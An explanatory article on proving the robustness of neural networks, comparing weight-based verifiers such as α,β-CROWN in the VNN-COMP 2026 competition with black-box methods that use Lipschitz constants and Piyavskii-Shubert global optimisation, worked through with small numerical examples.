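# Scaling the formal verification of neural networks with black-box methods and global optimisation

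## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what changes when its inside is hidden?

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that it behaves correctly on every input in a given set, not only on the inputs someone has tested. Demand comes mainly from fields such as aviation, driving and medicine, where a rare error can have serious consequences. Specialists have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 verification problems.

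Nearly all of those tools read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Black-box methods instead repeatedly submit an input and read the output, and each such evaluation is called a query. These methods do not have to reason about the network's layers, however many there are, and they also work when the owner keeps the weights private, as the owners of many language models do. However, they have to support a claim about infinitely many inputs using a finite number of outputs.

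### From a network to a minimisation problem

In verification, a network is a function that takes $d$ numbers and returns a few scores. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and returns ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the label. Inside, the function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

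Very small changes to an input can change the label a network gives it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case in which changing a single pixel made a network classify a green traffic light as red. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The property they verify most often is local robustness, which means that there are no adversarial examples near one chosen image. For an image $x_0$ that the digit classifier correctly labels 7, local robustness requires the label to stay 7 when each pixel changes by at most $r$. The images that these changes can produce form the perturbation set. Pixels that may not change are constants, so $d$ counts only the inputs that vary, which is 784 if every pixel may change and 8 if only eight may.

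The size of the set depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the distance between two images. The example uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With $r = 0.1$, the ℓ∞ norm allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 is therefore a far smaller set, and a proof for it is a far weaker result. Some authors use ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, which limits how many pixels change but not by how much. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

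The property now fits into one formula. Define the margin as the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival,

$$m(x) = f_7(x) - \max_{j \neq 7} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the score for digit $j$. The margin is positive exactly when 7 wins, so the network is robust if and only if

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le r} m(x) > 0.$$

Verifying a claim about infinitely many images therefore reduces to minimising a function and checking the sign of its minimum. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) prove the same equivalence with the signs reversed. In their version, the network is safe if and only if no other label ever scores higher than the original one, so a tie counts as safe. They treat this as one case of reachability analysis, which finds the lowest and highest values of a function of the network's outputs over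 the perturbation set. The interval between these values is the output range.

Verifiers usually compute lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin rather than its exact value. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) explains that a positive lower bound proves robustness, a negative upper bound proves a violation, and an interval containing zero is inconclusive. Any query gives an upper bound, because the smallest margin cannot exceed the margin at the queried point. A lower bound is much harder to establish because it must also hold at every point that has not been queried, and most of the work in this field goes into it.

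The maximum safe radius is the largest $r$ for which the label stays the same for every image within $r$ of the original. Adversarial examples give upper bounds on this radius, and robustness proofs give lower bounds. A verifier that checks robustness at a fixed $r$ can therefore be used to narrow down the maximum safe radius by bisection.

### Why a million passed tests are not a proof

Falsification is the search for one input that breaks the property. An attack algorithm typically follows the gradient of the scores towards a lower margin and stops when the label flips. The input it finds proves that the property is false, and anyone can check this by running the network on it. However, Ruan and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not justify concluding that no adversarial examples exist.

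The competition's rules reflect this asymmetry. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no comparable check for a reported proof. The true answer to a competition problem is generally unknown, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless a rival tool finds a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and an exposed error loses 150. Ladner and colleagues tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the permitted input set. If it meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, it still earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

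A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a decision. SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entries, aims to be sound but not complete. It runs an attack, then pushes the limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer to get guaranteed limits on the outputs (bound propagation), and returns "unknown" if those limits are too loose to settle the property. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes complete methods as computing the exact minimum and maximum. These methods usually need more computation and scale worse. Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound in practice even when its method is sound in theory. Huang and colleagues relay a report that Reluplex, an early verifier based on constraint solving, gave several wrong answers, and that rounding in its floating-point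 calculations was the suspected cause.

Suppose that an engineer tests a million images from the perturbation set of the digit 7, and the margin is positive every time. The set has $2^{784}$ corners alone, about $10^{236}$ images in which every pixel sits at one end of its allowed range. The larger problem is that a network that fails could produce the same million results. We can construct one from the network that passed by choosing a weighted sum of the pixels and a value of that sum that occurs somewhere in the set but at none of the tested images. A few additional ReLU neurons can form a narrow tent around that value, zero at every tested image and as high as we like at its peak. Subtracting the tent from the score for 7 gives a network that returns the same million outputs but misclassifies images that the engineer never tried.

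Some query-only tools draw the conclusion anyway. SobolBox, which came twelfth in 2026, spreads sample points evenly over the input set, refines the most promising ones with standard optimisers, and takes the lowest and highest outputs it has found as the output range. Because that range lies inside the true one, Sarthak Das, who wrote the tool, describes its proofs in the competition report as "high-confidence but unsound". The tool in *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) works similarly and passes its estimated range to Z3, a logic solver. Z3 reasons exactly, but its result still depends on that estimate.

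What restrains the tent is a limit on steepness. If the margin can fall only so fast, a tested image with a positive margin rules out failures close to it, though not in regions far from every test. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. It is a number $K$ for which

$$|m(x) - m(y)| \le K \, \|x - y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs in the set. With $K$ in hand, one query carries information about its surroundings. Say the margin at the original image is 0.6 and $K = 2$ in the ℓ∞ norm. If no pixel moves by more than $r$, the margin cannot fall below $0.6 - 2r$, so a single query proves robustness for every $r$ below 0.3. With $K = 60$ the same query is good only for $r$ below 0.01, and anyone who wants a larger radius needs further queries to cover the gaps. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives the general rule: over a ball of radius $r$ the output stays within $Kr$ of its value at the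 centre.

The calculation is reliable only if $K$ is large enough. Suppose it uses $K = 2$ when the true figure is 6. The margin could then reach zero at a distance of 0.1, well inside the certified region. $K$ must also be a bound for the margin itself, in the norm used to measure distance. If each score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the margin can change by up to $2K$, because it is the difference between two scores. The same inequality applies to functions other than neural networks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the brightness of a single pixel as a camera turns, then passes the resulting bounds to a verifier that does read the network's weights.

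### Three levels of access

With full access to the weights, a verifier can follow the calculation from layer to layer. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts, bounds each part, and splits again wherever a bound is too loose. Such methods can prove a great deal, but someone has to work out the mathematics and write the code for every type of layer. The entry Bright currently handles only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU functions, and Agate could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input.

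DeepGO, the tool of Ruan and colleagues, needs much less. It uses the weights to compute a Lipschitz constant, and after that it only queries the network. It never uses the intermediate results. For a layer with the hyperbolic tangent function, the size of the weight matrix (its operator norm) is a valid constant, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives one for the whole network. In one test, Ruan and colleagues let eight pixels of a small image of a zero take any value. The network's confidence in "0" was 99.95% on the original image, and DeepGO computed a range of 74.36% to 99.98% for the altered images. Confidences add up to 100%, so no other digit could exceed 25.64%, and the label could not change even after allowing for the error tolerance of 0.05.

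The strictest black-box tools use only a network's outputs. One of these, DeepAgn, estimates $K$ from the slopes between its own queries. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. Because DeepAgn needs only outputs, it applies to many kinds of network. The team ran it on a text-recognition network that mixes convolutional and recurrent layers, and knew of no other verifier that could handle that network. But the proof depends on an estimate, and in one of the paper's experiments too small a $K$ produced a false safe radius. The paper also gives a maximum safe radius of 0.1591 for an audio classifier, yet states that the network remains safe at a perturbation of 0.2. These figures contradict each other if they refer to the same clip and the same scale.

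DeepGO and DeepAgn are less distinct than their descriptions suggest. Ruan and colleagues say that DeepGO needs a Lipschitz constant, $K$, which they obtain from the network's weights and activation functions. They also offer a practical shortcut that updates $K$ from the steepest slope observed so far, multiplied by a safety factor. A user who relies on this shortcut gives up the constant computed from the weights, which may be why Zhang and colleagues, in a table comparing verifiers, list DeepGO as needing only the network's confidence values.

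### Four families of methods and two barriers

Huang and colleagues sorted the verification methods of their day into four families, and separately by the kind of guarantee each method gives. Put together with the access that each requires, their scheme looks like this:

| Family | How it works | Guarantee | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving | Turns the network into equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver | A definite yes or no | Weights |
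| Over-approximation | Computes a set that is certain to contain all possible outputs | A bound on one side | Weights |
| Search | Explores a finite grid of inputs or of hidden-layer values | Bounds that converge | Hidden layers, or outputs plus a Lipschitz constant |
| Global optimisation | Looks for the lowest and highest output over the whole set | Bounds that converge | Outputs plus a Lipschitz constant |

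DeepGO is the survey's main example of global optimisation, and the later DeepAgn belongs in the same category. According to the survey, the boundaries between categories are not strict, and the leading tools have since blurred them further. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses both over-approximation and splitting, and on smaller networks it also calls a constraint solver. The table leaves out methods with a statistical guarantee, which attach a probability to their answer.

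The number of hidden neurons limits methods that read the weights, such as Reluplex, while the number of inputs that may vary limits methods that query the network, such as DeepGO. The verification problem is NP-complete with respect to each number, which means that nobody has an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The 2026 benchmarks show how independent a network's parameter count is from its number of varying inputs. In the list that Ladner and colleagues give, one family of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two varying inputs, while the smaller networks in another family have about 575,000 parameters and at least 784 varying inputs. SobolBox returns "unknown" when more than 21,201 inputs vary. VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has about 150,000 varying inputs.

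## Why does a network's size slow the methods that read its weights?

A ReLU unit is a hidden neuron and its ReLU function. If the weighted sum that reaches the function is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum to the next layer. Otherwise, it is off and passes on zero. The unit is linear in either state. If a verifier determines that each unit stays in one state for all inputs in the perturbation set, it can treat the network as one linear function there. It can then easily find the minimum by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the result.

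An exact verifier has to consider two cases for each unit whose sum is positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others. With $k$ of these undecided units, there are up to $2^k$ on/off patterns. Each pattern leaves a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly, so the difficulty comes from the number of patterns.

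The standard small example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units in six layers, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most of these can never occur. The 50 units in the first layer divide the five-dimensional input space along 50 flat boundaries into at most 2.4 million regions, far fewer than the layer's $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, conceivable patterns. Applying the same limit to all six layers still allows about $10^{38}$ patterns, far too many to list.

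Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to these networks in 2017. The method delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible. Ladner and colleagues note that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs did not finish. Networks with a few hundred units were therefore already close to the limit of exact verification.

### What the hardness result implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-complete in the number of hidden neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. The reduction turns any such formula into a network and a property.

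SAT ReLU, one of the 2026 competition benchmarks, does this with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A clause such as "a or b or not c" needs only one unit, for example

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable are enough to compute $\min(x, 1-x)$, which is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, and so rules out the values in between. The property to verify is that these quantities are never all zero at once. A counterexample is a choice of values that satisfies the formula, and a proof shows that no such choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

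This result covers only the worst case, so it does not predict how long a verifier needs for a network trained to recognise digits. Verifiers can still succeed even on networks built from formulas. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, some with as many as 100 variables. The result also does not apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown", because such a verifier can use a rough bound that it computes quickly for any network. Each variable in the construction adds an input as well as units, so the result does not show that a network with many units but few varying inputs must be slow to verify.

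### Bounding the output without listing the cases

Modern verifiers begin with bound propagation. Its simplest form, interval bounds, keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. Calculating these values takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it ignores how the units depend on each other.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

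$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval bounds put $y$ between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two units are never on together. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ recovers the true range. The second unit is always off for $x \ge 0$ and the first is always off for $x \le 0$, so the bounds on each half put $y$ between 0 and 1.

Linear bound propagation gets the right answer here without a split. Its best-known version, CROWN, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

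$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first unit and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. They add up to 1, the true maximum. The lower bound depends on the slopes $\lambda$, and any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound. With equal slopes, the two lower lines cancel to 0, the true minimum. With slopes of 1 and 0, they add up to $x$, which only shows that $y$ is at least −1. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

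In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's values, until only the inputs remain. This gives one linear function that lies below the output everywhere in the perturbation set and another that lies above it. CROWN computes these functions by matrix multiplication, and the number of multiplications does not double with each undecided unit.

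### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds loosen quickly as layers are added. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds the two results. The result is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4 because they treat the sum and the difference as independent. If we extend this pattern to ten layers, the true range grows to ±32 and the interval bounds to ±1,024.

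Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect on networks from an earlier competition. They split each layer's calculation between two GPUs (graphics processors) and, to limit communication between them, used interval bounds for some inner layers and linear bounds elsewhere. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the lower bounds matched those from a single GPU to within rounding error. For four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and for six layers by up to 792. The bounds remained valid, but a bound that is off by 792 is unlikely to prove anything about a classifier's scores.

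Linear bounds loosen less because they keep track of the inputs, and they lose no precision in a layer without undecided units. The loss comes from the gap between the two lines. At $z = 0$ the upper line lies above the true value by $-lu/(u-l)$, which is 0.5 if the sum ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 if it ranges from −2 to 2. The true range of each sum is unknown, so the verifier has to use its own bounds for $l$ and $u$. Loose bounds in one layer therefore widen the gaps in the next, which loosens the bounds there too. Loose bounds also make more units undecided. A unit whose sum always lies between 0.1 and 0.8 is permanently on, but the verifier has to treat it as undecided if its bounds for the sum are −0.3 and 1.2.

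### Splitting where the bound is too loose

Branch and bound combines these cheap bounds with the case distinctions of exact methods. Suppose we want to prove that

$$y = |x| - |x - 0.5|$$

stays below 0.75 for $x$ between −1 and 1. A network can compute this function with four ReLU units, two for each absolute value. The true maximum is 0.5. Interval bounds give 2 and the best linear bounds give 1, so neither proves the property. Now split at $x = 0$. On the left half all four units are decided and $y$ is exactly −0.5. On the right half $|x|$ equals $x$, and linear bounds give a maximum of 0.5. One split completes the proof, although four undecided units allow sixteen patterns on paper.

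Verifiers can split the range of an input, as here, or the state of a unit. According to its developers, PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks. If a unit lies deep inside the network, the condition "this unit is on" can describe a complicated region of the perturbation set. A straightforward verifier solves a linear program for each such region. α,β-CROWN avoids these linear programs with a method that the "β" in its name refers to. It builds the condition into the bound calculation through extra adjustable multipliers, so a GPU can process thousands of regions together.

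*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the procedure on a small example where the property is false. The verifier returns a number for each region, and a positive number proves that the property holds there. For the whole input set it returns −2.7 and a suspected counterexample, but running the network on that input shows that it doesn't violate the property. Splitting on one unit gives two regions with values of −2.52 and −2.65, and their suspected counterexamples are also false. Splitting both regions gives four. Two have positive values and need no further work, one has −0.75 and would need another split, and the one with −2 contains a real counterexample, which ends the search.

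Fukuda and colleagues propose exploring the most suspicious region first. In the example, this means continuing from −2.65 and skipping the other branch, which saves two bound calculations. They report speedups of up to 24.7 times in tests on 552 problems. The order matters mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof requires settling every region.

Other improvements reduce the number of regions. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, records combinations of unit states that it has already ruled out and skips every region that contains them. The developers of α,β-CROWN describe a method that discards already-proved parts of regions, and say it cut the total running time by more than half on one group of control problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their statement.

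The 2026 results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the proposers of three image benchmarks had removed the problems that plain linear bounds could already prove.

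### Where the memory goes

A verifier that processes thousands of regions together has to hold them all in memory. For each region, α,β-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for the ReLU units, with separate sets for the different bounds it computes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a handwritten-digit network with six layers of 256 units and 1.5 MB of weights. With a batch size of 4,096, it peaked at 1,537 MB, almost all of it for slopes. A convolutional network with 95 MB of weights needed more than 4 GB for slopes. Even a tiny image-recognition transformer, with 75,000 parameters and 0.3 MB of weights, peaked at 1,020 MB.

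Their paper adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several GPUs, although they tested only two GPUs at a time. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation of each layer. It loosened the bounds in deep networks but works well on a wide, shallow one. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units (more than a billion weights), it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two.

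Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of each layer's weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs that layer, and discards it afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds matched those from a single GPU to the last bit. For a network with four layers of 8,192 units, peak memory fell from 14.8 GB to 9.8 GB.

Both savings apply to a single calculation of bounds without splitting. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin added branch and bound to the digit network, sharding saved no memory. Each GPU peaked at 1,541 MB, slightly more than one GPU working alone, because sharding divides the weights but not the slopes. They also used sharding to prove a property of a large CIFAR-100 classifier, but they could prove it on a single GPU with slightly less memory, and neither run needed a split. So far, their work allows for wider networks but does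 not extend what branch and bound can prove. They name dividing the slopes as the next step.

### How far the methods have come

In VNN-COMP, teams submit their tools and choose the settings, and the organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which should add up to at most six hours. A benchmark with 200 problems therefore allows less than two minutes per problem on average, and a problem counts as unsolved if the tool doesn't solve it within the time limit. Each tool's points on a benchmark are scaled relative to the best tool's, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. In 2026 it grew to 30 benchmarks and thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021.

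In 2026 the regular track contained 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, which suggests that the main techniques are now documented well enough for others to rebuild them quickly.

Verification tools have become faster on ACAS Xu since 2017, partly because of faster hardware. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for all but a few.

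The overall figure of 94% is harder to interpret. Almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without them its share is 91%. Its developers also proposed seven of the benchmarks, although these contain 147 of the 209 problems that it failed to solve. The results by benchmark are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
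|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
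| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

All 18 answers for VGG-16, the largest network, were proofs. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, allowed changes to anything from one randomly chosen pixel to the whole image. His description does not give the maximum size of these changes, so the result does not show that VGG-16 withstands changes that anyone would notice. On MetaRoom the sets of allowed inputs are certainly tiny, with the camera moving by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. In the transformer problems each colour value may change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Small sets are easier to verify because fewer units change state within them.

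Some of the answers may also be unreliable. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The proposers had removed nearly all the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample, so they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

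Even accepted answers can conflict. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. That is 51 answers for 50 problems, so the competition counted at least one property as both proved and violated, probably because it has a tolerance for borderline counterexamples.

### What makes a network large for a verifier

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem but only 62% of those on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The proposers had filtered out the easy transformer problems, so these percentages are not a fair comparison of the two architectures. But the transformers are also hard because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function than a ReLU network, and the verifier has to compute bounds for each of them.

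ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, provides more direct evidence. Given a network and a property, it rewrites the network to compute exactly the same function, but with decided units turned into undecided ones. This makes the property harder to verify without changing whether it holds. On a benchmark that mixes rewritten networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, while SuperSimple, which cannot split, solved 52.

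Certified training can make a network easier to verify by including guaranteed bounds in the quantity that training minimises. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six convolutional image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs still reached the limit without an answer. These runs alone used about 35 days of computing time.

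| Data and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
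| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the share of unsolved cases at a radius of 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. Surprisingly, the larger perturbation set was also easier to verify, probably because training for a radius of 8/255 pushes the network towards a simpler function, with fewer undecided units and tighter bounds. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images from about 84% to 57%.

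For a verifier that reads the weights, a network is large if many of its units are undecided over the perturbation set and it has many layers through which the bounds can loosen. More parameters make each bound calculation slower and take up more memory, but the number of parameters does not determine how many calculations a proof needs.

The unsolved properties in Kaulen's experiment also leave it unclear whether the wide CIFAR-10 network or the one of standard width is more robust, even after 1,000 seconds per property. At 2/255, the wide network is correct and robust on at least 60.28% of the test images, and on 74.61% if all the unsolved properties are true. The range for the network of standard width is 66.04% to 72.62%, which overlaps with that of the wide network.

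## How can global optimisation turn queries into a proof?

The Lipschitz constant $K$ lets a verifier draw conclusions about inputs it has not queried. If a single query at the centre of the perturbation set is not enough for a proof, the verifier has to add more, and global optimisation is a way to choose them well. Piyavskii and Shubert each published the standard algorithm in 1972.

### The saw-tooth bound

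Suppose that only one input $x$ varies and that we want the minimum of a function $w(x)$, such as a classifier's margin. Methods of this kind usually need $K$ in advance, as *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) points out, so take it as known for now. A query at a point $y$ gives the value $w(y)$. Since $w$ cannot fall by more than $K$ per unit of distance,

$$w(x) \ge w(y) - K|x - y|$$

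for every permitted $x$. The right-hand side is an upside-down V with its peak at the queried point. Each query adds another V, and all of them lie on or below $w$. The highest of them at each point is therefore also a lower bound:

$$H(x) = \max_{y \text{ queried}} \big( w(y) - K|x - y| \big).$$

The graph of $H$ is a sawtooth that touches $w$ at every queried point and dips below it in between. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) treats maximisation, which is the same problem with the sign reversed, and notes that the bound holds everywhere if $K$ is valid and the function values are exact.

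Take two neighbouring queries at $a$ and $b$. The line falling from the left and the line falling from the right meet at

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{w(b) - w(a)}{2K},$$

and their height at that point is

$$z = \frac{w(a) + w(b)}{2} - \frac{K(b-a)}{2}.$$

No point between $a$ and $b$ can have a value below $z$, so we call $z$ the interval's floor. The lowest floor across all intervals is the proved lower bound, $l$. The lowest value found by any query is the upper bound, $u$.

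The algorithm first queries both ends of the input's range. It then picks the interval with the lowest floor, queries the point $x_{\text{new}}$, and splits the interval at that point. It repeats this until $u - l \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance.

This takes little bookkeeping. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) describes a version that stores only the lowest point of each interval instead of building the whole saw-tooth. A new query splits only the interval in which it falls, and the two parts always get the same floor, halfway between the old floor and the value just observed.

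### Five queries that prove a function positive

Let $w(x) = |x - 0.3| + 0.2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and assume $K = 2$. The true minimum is 0.2, at $x = 0.3$, but the algorithm has access only to the values it queries. The aim is to prove that $w$ is positive everywhere.

The queries at the two ends give $w(0) = 0.5$ and $w(1) = 0.9$. The floor between them is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9}{2} - \frac{2 \times 1}{2} = -0.3,$$

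so a negative value is still possible. The lines meet at $0.5 - 0.4/4 = 0.4$, and a query there gives 0.3. Both new intervals, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1, have a floor of 0, halfway between −0.3 and 0.3.

The two floors are equal, so the algorithm can take either interval first. In the left-hand interval, the lines meet at 0.25, where $w$ is 0.25, and the two parts get floors of 0.125. The overall lower bound stays at 0 because the right-hand interval still has a floor of 0. In that interval, the lines meet at 0.55, where $w$ is 0.45, and the two parts get floors of 0.225. The lowest floor is now 0.125, which proves that $w$ is positive.

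| Queries so far | Latest query | Value found | Proved lower bound $l$ | Best value found $u$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.3125 | 0.2125 | 0.125 | 0.2125 | 0.0875 |
| 7 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0.16875 | 0.2125 | 0.04375 |

Finding the minimum to within 0.05 takes seven queries, as the last two rows show, whereas five are enough to determine the minimum's sign. We could stop the search at any row, and both bounds would still be valid.

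An attack that follows the slope downwards would reach 0.3 almost at once and would not need to query 0.55. The algorithm has to query there because the earlier values do not rule out a second dip on the right. No method could have proved a lower bound above 0.125 from the same five values and slope limit, because the saw-tooth itself passes through all five points, has slopes of at most 2, and has a minimum of 0.125.

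The fourth and sixth queries do not change the lower bound. Ruan and colleagues, who use this algorithm in DeepGO, state that the bound rises strictly with every query, but this is true only if no two intervals tie for the lowest floor. Their convergence proof also assumes that the queries eventually fill the whole interval, although the method saves queries by skipping unpromising regions.

The conclusion is still correct. While the search is running, $u - l > \varepsilon$, and the next query goes to a point where the saw-tooth has height $l$. The queries on either side have values of at least $u$, and the lines between have slope $K$, so the new point is more than $\varepsilon / K$ away from both. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into an interval, so the search must stop. With $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an interval of length 1, the limit is 40 queries.

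How far the search stays below that limit depends on the function's shape. The seven queries here are fewer than the 21 that an evenly spaced grid would use to guarantee the same tolerance for any function with $K = 2$. On a flat function, however, no region looks more promising than another, so the algorithm keeps halving every interval and needs 33 queries, more than the grid. A proof of robustness can often stop sooner, because it only has to show that the function is positive. If the flat function equals 0.6 everywhere, three queries are enough.

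*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) calls an algorithm of this kind "certified" because it returns the best value found along with a guaranteed limit on its error, the gap $u - l$. Tools such as SobolBox cannot provide this limit.

### How DeepGO states the problem

DeepGO applies the saw-tooth search to $w(x) = o(f(x))$, where $f$ is the network and $o$ is any function of its outputs that has a Lipschitz constant. If $o$ returns the confidence for one label, searches that minimise $w$ and $-w$ give the output range. Every value between the two ends also occurs for some permitted input, because $w$ is continuous.

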